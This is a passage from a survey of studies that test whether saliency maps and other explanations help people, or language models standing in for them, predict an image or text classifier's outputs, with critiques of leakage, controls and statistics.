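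Another possible explanation was that the fox maps were too complex to read. The researchers estimated a map's complexity by its compressed file size. Simpler maps were more useful on the huskies, but the fox maps were not noticeably more complex than the rest.

### "Where" but not "what"

Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that a saliency map shows *where* the important region is but not *what* in that region matters. If a map marks the ears of a fox, the network could be responding to their length, shape or colour. Müller's white foreground is another example. This hardly matters with the wolves, because the viewer sees snow marked in one picture and grass in another and can tell what matters. When the marked regions of both classes look alike, as with two foxes' ears, the viewer can't tell from the map which feature the network is using.

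The researchers tested this explanation by taking the patches each method marked as most important for each class and measuring how similar the two classes' patches looked. They used LPIPS, an automatic measure that agrees fairly well with human judgments of similarity. If the explanation is right, maps should be less useful where the patches are more alike.

The results roughly match this. The similarity scores run from 0.24 to 0.31 for the huskies and wolves and from 0.38 to 0.41 for the foxes. Across all 18 combinations of method and dataset, the correlation between similarity and usefulness is about −0.75. It is even stronger in the husky data alone, where Grad-CAM had the least similar patches and the highest usefulness.

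Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that maps stop being useful above some threshold of similarity. The leaf results don't fit this well, because Integrated Gradients scored 0.411 on the leaves, slightly higher than any method scored on the foxes, yet significantly improved people's predictions.

The larger difficulty is that the explanations failed on only one dataset, which differed from the others in more than how similar the patches looked. One sentence can describe the wolf classifier's rule, but nobody knows whether the network's confusions between foxes follow any rule that a person could learn from 15 photographs. If they don't, no explanation would have helped, whether it showed "where", "what" or both. Comparing the maps with explanations written by people, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, would show whether anyone can learn to predict this network at all.

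### Adding the "what"

If maps failed on the foxes because the "what" was missing, supplying it should help. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), some of whom had worked on the earlier study, tried this in *CRAFT* with the same test. CRAFT cuts many small crops from the pictures that the classifier assigns to a class and records the network's internal activations for each crop in a table $A$. It then approximates $A$ by a product $UW^{\mathsf{T}}$ of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Each column of $W$ is a recurring pattern of activations, which the researchers call a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each crop shows each concept.

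For each concept, viewers see the image crops that show it most strongly and a heatmap of where it occurs in a given picture. To rank the concepts, CRAFT varies their strengths at random and measures how much of the variation in the network's output is due to each. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that ResNet50 labelled "shovel". CRAFT's two main concepts for it look like dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling, and an ordinary heatmap would not have suggested the ski pants.

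On the husky and wolf images, people with CRAFT correctly predicted 94.5 percent of the classifier's answers, which gave CRAFT a usefulness score of 1.53. People who saw the concepts without the heatmaps scored 1.38, about the same as Grad-CAM's 1.34. Seeing which concepts the classifier used was therefore about as useful as seeing which parts of the image it used, and seeing both was better than seeing either alone. On the leaf images, CRAFT scored 1.15, only slightly more than SmoothGrad.

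On the foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87. Its participants were right 52 percent of the time, which is close to guessing and below the average for each of the six attribution methods. This counts against "where, not what" as a full explanation of the failure, because the foxes were the case it was meant to explain. The explanation could still hold if CRAFT's concepts were the wrong ones, since a crop of a fox's ear doesn't tell the viewer whether the ear's length or colour matters. But it is just as likely that there was no simple rule to find.

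The comparison with the older methods is also less secure than it looks. Fel and colleagues recruited 22 to 32 people for each new condition and compared them with the no-map group of the earlier study, whose scores they reprinted unchanged. Colin and colleagues had designed the test to allow this, so that new methods would be easy to evaluate. But participants were not randomly assigned to see CRAFT or no map, and the two studies selected their workers by slightly different criteria. These differences could easily account for the 1-point lead over SmoothGrad on the leaves, though hardly for the 33-point gain on the huskies.

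### A partial replication in 2025

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, repeated the test with new participants in every condition, and CRAFT's advantage disappeared. They analysed data from 465 people, kept the huskies and the foxes, and replaced the leaves with otters and beavers. On the huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 0.89, which is worse than no explanation. As in the earlier study, the researchers' own method scored best. VisionLogic scored 1.25, and it works by finding the regions of a picture that, when blurred, switch off the internal features behind the classifier's answer.

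| | No explanation | CRAFT | VisionLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2% | 60.5% (0.89) | 85.3% (1.25) |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0% | 89.4% (1.00) | 98.1% (1.10) |
| Kit fox or red fox | 85.7% | 78.5% (0.92) | 83.8% (0.98) |

The two tests of CRAFT probably differed in more than the participants. People without explanations predicted 86 percent of the fox answers in 2025, compared with 60 percent in 2022. This large difference suggests that the classifier or the photographs had changed. For instance, the classifier may have been right more often, so that people could predict its answer by naming the fox. The high accuracy without explanations in 2025 also left little room for improvement, since perfect predictions would have scored only 1.17. The 2025 fox result therefore adds little to the earlier ones, which also showed no method beating the no-explanation group.

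Geng and colleagues also criticise the statistics of the earlier work. Analysis of variance, the standard test for differences between several groups, assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so scores cluster near that limit when many people do well. They found no check of this assumption in the earlier papers, and their own data violated it, so they used tests that compare ranks instead. The criticism is fair, but it matters mainly for borderline results such as SmoothGrad's on the huskies (p = 0.034) or Integrated Gradients' on the leaves (p = 0.03). Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on the huskies is too large to depend on the choice of test.

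Geng and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, so they did not retest that gain. It is unclear whether they tested any ordinary saliency map. They describe their control as a map of visually striking regions, but the paper they cite for it introduced the plain gradient method. If they used gradient maps, the control group's score of 0.92 on the huskies would be a second poor result for that method.

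## Simulation tests on text, with people and with language models as participants

Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative is given the review "The script is thin and the pacing is slow, but the two leads are delightful." Almost anyone will guess that the classifier's output was "positive" if an attribution method highlights "delightful", and "negative" if it highlights "thin" and "slow". Either guess is likely to be right, because the method highlights the words that contributed most to whatever output the classifier gave.

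Suppose a review says that the script is thin but the leads are delightful, and the saliency map highlights "delightful". A participant who knows English can predict the classifier's output from that word while learning little about the classifier, a problem called leakage. The classifier might give extra weight to whatever follows "but", or it might respond to strong words anywhere in the review. Both rules fit the highlighting. If the review put the delightful leads first and the thin script last, the two rules would produce different outputs, and the participant couldn't tell which to expect.

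A program could highlight every word in a review that has the same sentiment as the classifier's output. People who saw the highlighting would score very well, although it would contain no information about the classifier except its output. Leakage also affects image studies. For example, Alqaraawi's participants could read a class score from the amount of red in a map.

### Highlighted words on the test item

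In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) asked crowd workers to read a document with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guess how a small neural network had labelled it. One network labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 83 percent accuracy, and another labelled newsgroup messages as Christian or atheist with 94 percent accuracy. The instructions and practice questions included cases where the network was wrong, so that workers would not simply label the documents themselves. Nguyen collected 8,100 guesses about films from 445 workers and 7,200 about messages from 406, paying 3 cents per guess.

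The highlighted words came from LIME, the plain gradient, or word omission, which deletes each word in turn and measures how much the probability of the network's output falls. A control condition highlighted random words.

On the film reviews, workers correctly predicted 85.1 percent of the outputs with gradient highlighting and 52.2 percent with random highlighting, a gain of 33 points, compared with 21 for Grad-CAM on the huskies and wolves. On the newsgroup messages, they predicted 79.0 and 61.6 percent. The largest gains were on the network's errors. When the network had misclassified a positive film review as negative, highlighting ten words chosen by the gradient raised workers' accuracy from 35.5 to 72.9 percent. People in the cats and horses study, who saw no maps of the test images, did much worse on false negatives.

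Leakage probably accounts for much of the difference. Nguyen also replaced some of the ten highlighted words with random ones. Averaged over all guesses, accuracy was 86 percent with ten genuine words, 65 percent with two, and 53 percent with none. Two words from a whole review can easily hint at the network's answer while showing very little about how it works.

The control condition also exaggerates the benefit, because the control group saw random highlighting rather than none. The network was right about 100 of the 162 film reviews. A worker who ignored the highlighting and correctly judged each review's sentiment would have scored 62 percent, about ten points more than the workers who saw random words highlighted. Those workers may have looked for meaning in the random highlighting. Nguyen's experiment can't settle this, because it had no group without highlighting.

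The cases where highlighting failed are more informative. One message clearly came from the atheist newsgroup, but the network confidently labelled it Christian. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail", "seminary", "question" and "proofs", which were all more common in the Christian newsgroup. Deleting a few of them changed the output, so the explanation scored well on the automatic measure. Workers still guessed "atheism", because most of these words have no religious meaning to a reader who doesn't know the training data. In another case, the network had learned to treat "quentin" and "clint" as signs of a good film, and most workers again guessed wrong.

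Highlighted words leak the classifier's output only when the reader associates them with the same label as the classifier does. If the test items are highlighted, participants therefore score high when the classifier relies on the words a person would rely on, and low when it relies on something odd, which is when people most need an explanation.

This may also be why Nguyen found a link between faithfulness and usefulness that Colin and colleagues did not. One automatic measure, the average fall in the output's probability as the ten top-ranked words were removed, correlated positively with the workers' accuracy on the film reviews. The correlation was strongest (0.37) for reviews the network had wrongly classified as negative. The words whose removal lowers the probability most are often those with the strongest sentiment, which also reveal the answer to the workers.

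### Predicting before and after the explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal aimed to remove leakage from the test. They noted that participants in three earlier studies, including Nguyen's, had made predictions for the same items the explanations covered. They also knew of no study that had compared the same examples with and without explanations.

Their forward simulation test has four phases:

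1. The participant studies 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. The examples disappear, and the participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new items.
3. The same 16 examples return, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the same new items again.

The test items never have explanations, so an explanation can't reveal the model's output. The effect of the explanations is each participant's accuracy in phase 4 minus their accuracy in phase 2.

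The counterfactual test has only two rounds. In the first, the participant sees an input, its correct label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicts the model's output for the edited version. In the second, the participant makes the same predictions again, this time with an explanation of the original output. The explanation can reveal the original output, but the participant has already seen it.

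Hase and Bansal also balanced the items. In the forward test, correct and incorrect outputs of both classes were equally common, so always guessing the true label would score 50 percent. In the counterfactual test, half the edits changed the model's output, so always answering "the same as before" would also score 50 percent. A screening test checked that participants understood this.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They worked in person for $15 an hour, and ten of them came back for a second session with different data and a different method. After exclusions, 39 sessions and 2,166 pairs of predictions remained. The models were neural networks that judged the sentiment of one-sentence film reviews (81 percent accurate) or predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year (83 percent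 accurate).

Of the five methods tested, only LIME produces a saliency map in the usual sense, a list of the five most important words or fields with their weights. *Anchor* gives a rule, such as a few words whose presence nearly guarantees the output. *Prototype* shows the most similar known case, with importance scores for the features that make it similar. *Decision boundary* shows a series of small edits that would reverse the output, and *Composite* combines the other four.

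The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of the 95 percent confidence interval in brackets. It groups the same responses in two ways, by data and by type of test.

| Method | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 (±9.6) | **+11.3 (±8.8)** | +5.7 (±9.1) | +5.3 (±10.6) |
| Anchor | +1.7 (±9.4) | +5.0 (±8.6) | +0.9 (±10.5) | +5.7 (±7.9) |
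| Prototype | +3.7 (±9.7) | +1.7 (±10.1) | −2.6 (±9.6) | **+9.5 (±8.6)** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 (±13.3) | +5.3 (±10.1) | −0.9 (±11.9) | +2.5 (±11.6) |
| Composite | +3.8 (±11.1) | +0.3 (±10.3) | −2.1 (±8.5) | +7.4 (±9.4) |

Before seeing explanations, participants averaged 63 percent on the film reviews and 71 percent on the income records. LIME helped significantly on the income records (p = 0.014), and Prototype helped significantly in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). No other change was significant. These two results are uncertain, because about one of the table's 20 comparisons would be expected to reach significance by chance even if the explanations had no effect.

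The estimated gain from highlighting words in film reviews is 1 point, with an interval from about −9 to +11, so the true effect could be a substantial benefit or substantial harm. Even the top of that interval is far below the 33 points Nguyen found, which suggests that a result can depend heavily on whether the highlighting is on the test item. The comparison is loose, since the texts, networks and participants also differed, and Nguyen compared LIME with random highlighting.

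LIME may have worked better on the income records than on the reviews because every record has the same fields. A participant who sees that education had a large weight in one record can use this for the next, but a word like "bittersweet" may not occur in another review.

The counterfactual test is difficult for LIME for a different reason, which is that its weights cannot show what a new word would do in place of the original one. In one item, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The edited version replaced three words, one of them with "devoid", and the output changed to negative. LIME gave small weights to the words in the original, and only 7 of 13 answers were right after participants saw explanations from the various methods.

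Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round only to the explanations. This claim is slightly too strong, because participants also studied the examples again and had a second try at every item. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have shown how much this repetition contributed. Some participants also found it hard to remember the examples while predicting, a problem Colin and colleagues later avoided by leaving the examples on display.

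Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model gave its output. LIME and Composite received the highest ratings, but the ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On the film reviews, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

### Replacing people with a language model

A study like this, with margins of around 10 points, would need several times as many participants to measure a modest benefit. Several researchers have therefore replaced the participants with a large language model, which they call a simulator or a judge. A program writes a prompt containing what a person would see: the instructions, perhaps some examples with the outputs of the model under study, and a test item. In one condition, the prompt also contains explanations. The program compares the simulator's answer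 with the output of the model under study, and the score is the proportion of matches.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, compared a language model's judgments with people's. They tested only free-text explanations that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave for their own answers, not saliency maps. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. A language model wrote up to ten such follow-up questions for each explanation. The judges decided whether the explanation logically implied an answer to the follow-up, using common sense where necessary, and could reply that it implied none. The researchers chose this narrower task over free guessing because people disagreed too much about what an explanation allowed them to infer.

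Three people judged each follow-up question, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level expected by chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Pair of judges | Yes/no factual questions | Choosing the better of two replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.504 | 0.265 |
| A person and GPT-4 | 0.486 | 0.296 |
| A person and GPT-3.5 | 0.339 | 0.058 |

GPT-4 agreed with a person about as well as another person did, so Chen and colleagues used it in place of people for the choice between replies and kept human judges for the factual questions. This agreement is reasonably good evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for people on the factual questions. The evidence is weaker for the choice between replies, because people hardly agreed with each other and matching them is a low standard. In both tasks, agreement was measured on what a text implies, so it does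 not establish that GPT-4 would be misled by the same explanations as people or would learn as much from a set of examples.

The judges' predictions matched about 80 percent of the answers to the factual questions. No judge made predictions without the explanations, so this figure isn't evidence that the explanations helped.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) added this comparison, again with free text only. In its human study, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes/no answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a gain of about 15 correct answers out of 700 that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

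Language models gained much more from the explanations than people did. The weaker of two judges improved by about 31 points and the stronger by about 15. These averages cover a larger set of questions and explanations of three models, so they are not directly comparable with the human result. The judges could apparently decline to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge scored only 40.5 percent on one type of question, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing, so some of its improvement may come from answering more often.

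Hong and Roth compared people's predictions with a language model's on the questions that both had answered. The predictions matched 60 percent of the time without explanations and 59 percent with them, while random guesses between two answers would match 50 percent of the time. A language model can evidently interpret explanations as people do and still be a poor substitute for their predictions.

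### Attributions turned into sentences

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth tested saliency-type explanations of three small language models that answered questions about encyclopedia passages. An attribution method removed or altered parts of each passage, recorded how the answer changed, and ranked the sentences and words by importance. A fixed template turned the result into a sentence, such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'" (a token is a word or part of one). Hong and Roth compared these templated explanations with ones the models wrote themselves.

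The simulator, GPT-5-mini, received a question and the model's answer, then predicted the same model's answer to another question about the passage. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. The table gives the percentage-point gain, compared with giving no explanation, in how often the prediction exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
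| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Sentence and word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| The same evidence, rewritten fluently | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's rationale, written after its answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before its answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words, the closest equivalent of ordinary highlighting, did not help, but whole sentences helped a good deal and the models' step-by-step reasoning helped most. The choice of sentence mattered, since the most important sentence in the passage produced a gain of 16.9 points for Llama and a randomly chosen one only 4.5.

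However, the quoted sentence may have helped mainly by revealing part of the passage, rather than by explaining the model. The prompts that Hong and Roth print do not include the passage, so without an explanation the simulator had to predict an answer about a text it could not see. With an explanation, it received one sentence of that text, which may well have contained the answer to the follow-up question too. A sentence about the first question's topic is more likely to contain that answer than a random one, which would explain the result of the control. The same account would explain why fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit, since the rewritten version kept what was relevant to the first answer and left out other facts. It doesn't explain why adding one word to the quoted sentence halved the gain for Llama, which looks more like sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

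The same doubt applies to the step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved the simulator's predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers. About three-quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama, and probably came from information about the passage that would help anyone answer the question.

The researchers repeated the Llama tests with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator and found the same broad pattern. Reasoning still helped most, with a gain of 17.9 points. But the gain from the most important sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, so the measured usefulness of an attribution depends heavily on the simulator.

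### Reaching the answer without the explanation

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues studied this problem directly in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). Some of them had developed *ConSim*, which follows the design of Colin and colleagues but uses a language model as the participant. The language model is given 20 texts with a classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts without explanations. The classifier misclassifies about half of the 40 texts. The researchers tested word attributions, free-text rationales, and concepts, which for text are groups of words that represent a pattern in the classifier's activations.

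In one of their conditions, the simulator was given only the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations. It still matched the classifier's output more than 70 percent of the time on several datasets. Labelling every text correctly would have matched only 50 percent, because the classifier was wrong on half the texts. To reach 70 percent, the simulator must have reproduced at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because some texts mislead both.

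On a large set of film reviews, simulators given no examples identified the correct sentiment more than 90 percent of the time but matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews. A participant who ignored the classifier and labelled the reviews themselves would get similar results. Telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's outputs, even those it would disagree with, generally lowered its scores.

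Explanations had little effect on how well the four language models acting as simulators made their predictions. Word attributions from LIME significantly improved the predictions of Qwen-3.5-9B, but not those of Gemma-4-12B or Phi-4, and they made Llama-3.1-8B's predictions worse. Free-text rationales did not reliably help any of the four. Concepts helped three of them by about 1 to 3 points.

Poché and colleagues also used Qwen to compare ten attribution methods, including LIME, Occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. LIME came first, but its average lead over the others was between 0.1 and 0.4 points, and none of the 45 differences between pairs was significant. In a study with people and images, Colin and colleagues found a 17-point difference between Grad-CAM and the plain gradient on the huskies. The two studies differ too much to show that people would distinguish between these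 ten methods on text, but the test with Qwen doesn't help in choosing one.

Poché and colleagues think the simulator mostly solves the classification task itself and makes little use of the rest of the prompt. This fits their findings that predictions under different prompts agreed 77 to 90 percent of the time and that explanations helped most where the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. They acknowledge, however, that the explanations may simply have contained little useful information. They tested only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters and without extended reasoning. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it might also be even better at solving the task without one.

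To prevent this shortcut, *ConSim* had replaced class names with labels such as "Class_0". The simulator then can't answer "surgeon" just because a biography describes a surgeon, and must learn from the examples which label goes with which profession. But an explanation can also reveal which label goes with which profession. Poché and colleagues tested this with a useless explanation that only named the class, pairing Class_0 with the concept "surgeon". It beat every genuine concept method and scored 13.8 points above the condition without explanations. When the class names were visible, it made no significant difference.

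This is leakage again, although the test items had no explanations. Separating examples from test items keeps explanations from revealing the output for a test item, but they can still reveal what the labels mean. Word attributions could identify a class just as well, for example by highlighting "teeth" and "dentistry" beside "Class_0".

### What a simulated participant can replace

Experimenters can use a simulator to check a test before people take it. Poché and colleagues' condition with only the class names shows which outputs a participant could predict without any explanation, and an experimenter can replace those items. A similar check for leakage would give the simulator only the highlighted words from the review. If it can predict the output from them, a person's success on the same item is weak evidence of what they have learned.

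Language-model simulators can also identify very bad explanations with little effort. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, the share of correct predictions fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. People made these judgements, but GPT-4 agreed with people on this kind of judgement about as well as people agreed with each other. Simulators are less reliable for finer comparisons between attribution methods, because the results change considerably with the simulator and the wording.

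The experiments with simulators reveal little about how people misread a map. In these studies, the simulator received attributions as text, so it never had to interpret a colour scale or notice a faint highlight. Nguyen's workers had trouble when words that were important to the network meant nothing to them, and Hong and Roth's volunteers became far more confident but not much more accurate. A simulator may ignore an explanation too, but if it does so because it can already label the text, its score doesn't show whether people would understand the explanation, misread it or trust it too much.

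## Guessing a label from the map itself

In some experiments, participants see a saliency map of the test item, sometimes with nothing else, and have to work out which label it belongs to. The map is meant to give away the label here, but in a simulation test that would be a problem, because people could score well without learning anything about the model.

### Cat or dog

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people can tell which category a map explains. They took PASCAL VOC photographs that contained exactly two categories of object, such as a cat and a dog, and made maps for each category. They then asked 43 crowd workers which of the two categories each map depicted. The correct answer was the category the researchers had told the method to explain, regardless of what the network would have predicted. Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

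Two of the four kinds of map came from guided backpropagation and deconvolution, an older method that also changes how the gradient passes back through the network. Both methods draw fine lines around everything in the picture. The researchers made the other two kinds by multiplying each of these maps, pixel by pixel, by the Grad-CAM heatmap. This removes the lines wherever the heatmap shows no evidence for the class. Nine people judged each of 90 combinations of image and category, giving 810 answers for each kind of map.

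| Map | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.4% |
| Guided backpropagation × Grad-CAM | 61.2% |
| Deconvolution | 53.3% |
| Deconvolution × Grad-CAM | 61.2% |

Guided backpropagation produces nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog", so people should score near 50 percent. The paper doesn't explain why they scored lower. Multiplying the maps by Grad-CAM raised the score by 17 points, but people still got almost four in ten wrong. Deconvolution also did better than guided backpropagation, although the researchers thought its maps were less attractive.

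The researchers did not test the Grad-CAM heatmap alone. Without the photograph, it is a coloured blob in which nobody could recognise a cat. The lines from guided backpropagation supplied the animal's shape, and Grad-CAM only selected which animal to keep. But guided backpropagation's maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights, so much of what people needed to answer may have come from the photograph and not from anything the network had learned.

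### Four maps for one animal

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed participants a photograph of an animal and four saliency maps, one for each of the four classes with the highest scores, and asked them to pick the map for the true class. The network, a VGG-16, recognised 20 kinds of animal with 96.6 percent accuracy. Each survey had 24 questions and 20 to 25 participants, who knew some machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

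Grad-CAM did best of the nine methods, with people picking the right map 43.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A contrastive form of excitation backpropagation, which subtracts the evidence for other classes, reached 35.8 percent, and the plain gradient reached 31.7 percent. Integrated Gradients (22.2 percent) and FullGrad, which combines gradients from several layers (23.7 percent), were no better than guessing.

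FullGrad did very well in the same paper's other two experiments, which asked for ratings. Participants rated its maps the most consistent across pictures of the same bird, at 4.51 out of 5, and Grad-CAM's the least consistent, at 3.22. These ratings were a poor predictor of which maps people could match to a class.

Participants had no examples of the network's behaviour to learn from, so they could only compare the maps with the photograph. The photograph always showed the true class and mostly did not show the other three, which the network had confused with it to some degree. The sensible choice was therefore the map that best fitted the animal. Samuel and colleagues expected this, writing that the ideal map for the true class would separate the object from the background or highlight obvious distinguishing regions. They also point out that networks often rely on textures, colours and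 backgrounds. If this network recognised humpback whales partly by the sea, a faithful map would mark the water, and participants would probably reject it. Humpback whales were among the hardest classes in the survey, though nobody checked whether this was why.

A program that finds a named object and blanks out everything else would do almost perfectly on both tests without using the classifier. Given "cat", it would leave only the cat, and given an animal that isn't in the image, it would leave nothing. Neither study included such a control map, so their results can't separate what the maps show about the network from how well they outline the object. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies how a map's appearance affects whether people think it captures a given object. It treats this judgement as an important part of how people use explanations, but not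 the whole of it.

### Leaving only the highlighted region visible

Experimenters can also hide all of the photograph except the pixels ranked most important. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) did this in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, adapting Peek-a-boom, an online game in which one player uncovers parts of a picture and the other guesses what it shows. In their version, an attribution method ranked the pixels and a crowd worker guessed. The worker first saw the top 5 percent of pixels and chose from the correct label, several random wrong ones and "I don't know". After a wrong or unsure answer, the worker saw more of the picture. A method scored well if workers chose the correct label early.

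About 3,200 workers judged photographs of food and animals in this way. Grad-CAM beat the other three methods tested (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation), and none of four automatic metrics ranked the methods in the same order as people did. Lu and colleagues then graded the metrics by how closely they matched the human ranking, which is hard to defend for a reason they mention themselves. A network may recognise aeroplanes by the sky behind them. A faithful map then marks the sky, and a worker who sees only a patch of blue can't name the aeroplane. A metric of faithfulness should still give that map a high score.

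*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2024) compared image regions chosen by attribution methods with regions chosen by people. The study used 60 photographs of objects (lighthouses and windmills), rooms (offices and dining rooms) and landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). Only 5 percent of each photograph stayed visible. The attribution regions came from Grad-CAM or XRAI, applied to the decisions of a ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network. XRAI sums Integrated Gradients over patches of the image, so it marks connected areas instead of single pixels. The human regions came from 25 earlier participants, who had either looked at the relevant parts of the picture while an eye tracker recorded their gaze or outlined the part that mattered most.

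Participants saw a label such as "desert" for one second, then the visible region, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. The label was correct half the time. In the first experiment, with 24 people, the false labels came from any of the other five classes. Many were easy to reject, because someone who can't identify a dark square can still tell that it isn't a desert. In the second experiment, with 24 new people, a false label always came from the same type of picture, so a windmill might follow the word "lighthouse".

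The researchers also gave the same masked pictures to the ResNet. The table shows people's error rates in the second experiment and, after the semicolon, how many of the 20 pictures of each type the network got right. A picture counts as right if its true class was among the network's five highest scores.

| Region chosen by | Objects | Rooms | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0%; 7 | 6.2%; 0 | 12.9%; 1 |
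| Drawings | 4.2%; 16 | 9.0%; 0 | 10.4%; 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0%; 6 | 6.0%; 0 | 15.0%; 3 |
| XRAI | 7.5%; 10 | 16.2%; 0 | 19.4%; 0 |

On objects, people made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI, but on rooms they made far fewer with Grad-CAM. The regions shown may explain why. Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and hid the top, which distinguishes them. XRAI tended to show areas with clear edges, so in rooms it showed chair seats, table legs and computer screens that looked like dark squares, while Grad-CAM tended to show the dishes on a dining table. On landscapes, XRAI was again worse than the human regions, but Grad-CAM did not differ reliably from any of the others.

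The first experiment and the ratings that 32 of the participants gave afterwards showed broadly the same pattern. For rooms, they rated Grad-CAM's regions 7.2 out of 10 and XRAI's 4.5. Hase and Bansal found that ratings did not predict accuracy, but their participants rated how well an explanation showed the model's reasons. Participants here rated how well a region depicted its class, which is nearly the same question as in the matching task.

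These results are weak evidence about objects in general, since a lighthouse and a windmill are both tall buildings with a distinctive top. Each participant also saw every photograph four times, once with each kind of region. The study had no condition without maps, because showing the whole photograph would have made the task trivial, so it can compare the methods but can't show that any of them is useful.

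### The network's view of the same regions

Müller and colleagues conclude that the results for people and the network largely agree on the two attribution methods, but the evidence is weak. The network did better with XRAI on objects, by four pictures out of 20, and with Grad-CAM on landscapes, by three. Differences this small could easily arise by chance, and on rooms the network failed every time. The error rates of people and the network are also not comparable, because people chose between two answers and the network among 365 classes.

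People and the network differed more clearly on the human regions. People did equally well with eye movements and drawings, but on objects the network recognised 16 pictures from the drawings and only seven from the eye movements. It also did better with the drawings than with either explanation of its own decisions. The researchers suspect that the network did worse with the eye movements because those regions are scattered blobs with sharp edges, which people can ignore. As with the Deletion metric, the network may be reacting to a strange, mostly erased picture, so it may fail on the same region that it used in the full photograph.

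The network did better when the researchers uncovered more of each room. From about 25 percent visible, it did best with XRAI, the method that people had found hardest at 5 percent. Nobody tested people with the larger regions, so the ranking of the two methods for people may also hold only for very small regions.

*Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) instead hides the highlighted region. In its survey, 154 people saw faces with the marked areas covered and said whether each face was male or female, or happy or sad. A method scored higher the more mistakes people made, and the paper's own method scored higher than Grad-CAM and two of its variants. But covering the mouth makes it hard for people to recognise a smile whether or not the network was using the mouth.

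### Guessing the classifier's mistake

In all these tests, the correct answer was either a class that the experimenters had chosen or the picture's true label. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, instead asked crowd workers to identify the network's wrong answer. The workers saw a photograph and its correct label, learned that an algorithm had misidentified it, and had to pick the algorithm's label from five options. The other four options came at random from the rest of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

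Workers in the map condition saw five maps beside the photograph. One came from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from ExtremalPerturb, which searches for the small part of a picture that is enough to preserve the network's output. The three ExtremalPerturb maps showed 20, 40 and 50 percent of the picture, with the rest blacked out. The classifier was right on 78.67 percent of ImageNet pictures, and the study used only pictures it got wrong.

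The first experiment used 200 photographs, 100 in each condition, with nine answers per photograph. Accuracy was 81 percent without maps and 73 percent with them. The set shown without maps happened to contain more of an easy kind of error. Reweighting it to match the other set lowers its accuracy to about 79 percent, so the imbalance accounts for roughly 2 of the 8 points. The second experiment avoided this problem by using the same 200 new photographs in both conditions, with five answers per photograph in each. Accuracy was 73 percent without maps and 63 percent with them.

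In the second experiment, 63 people worked without maps and 42 different people worked with them, so the people with maps might have been less careful. The first experiment makes this explanation less likely, because 36 of its 45 workers took part in both conditions and maps still lowered the score. Across both experiments, 150 people gave 3,800 answers.

Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their apparent cause. These are the results of the second experiment:

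| Apparent cause of the error | Photographs | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object looks like the wrong class | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network used only part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The network labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The network relied on the setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The label in ImageNet is itself wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

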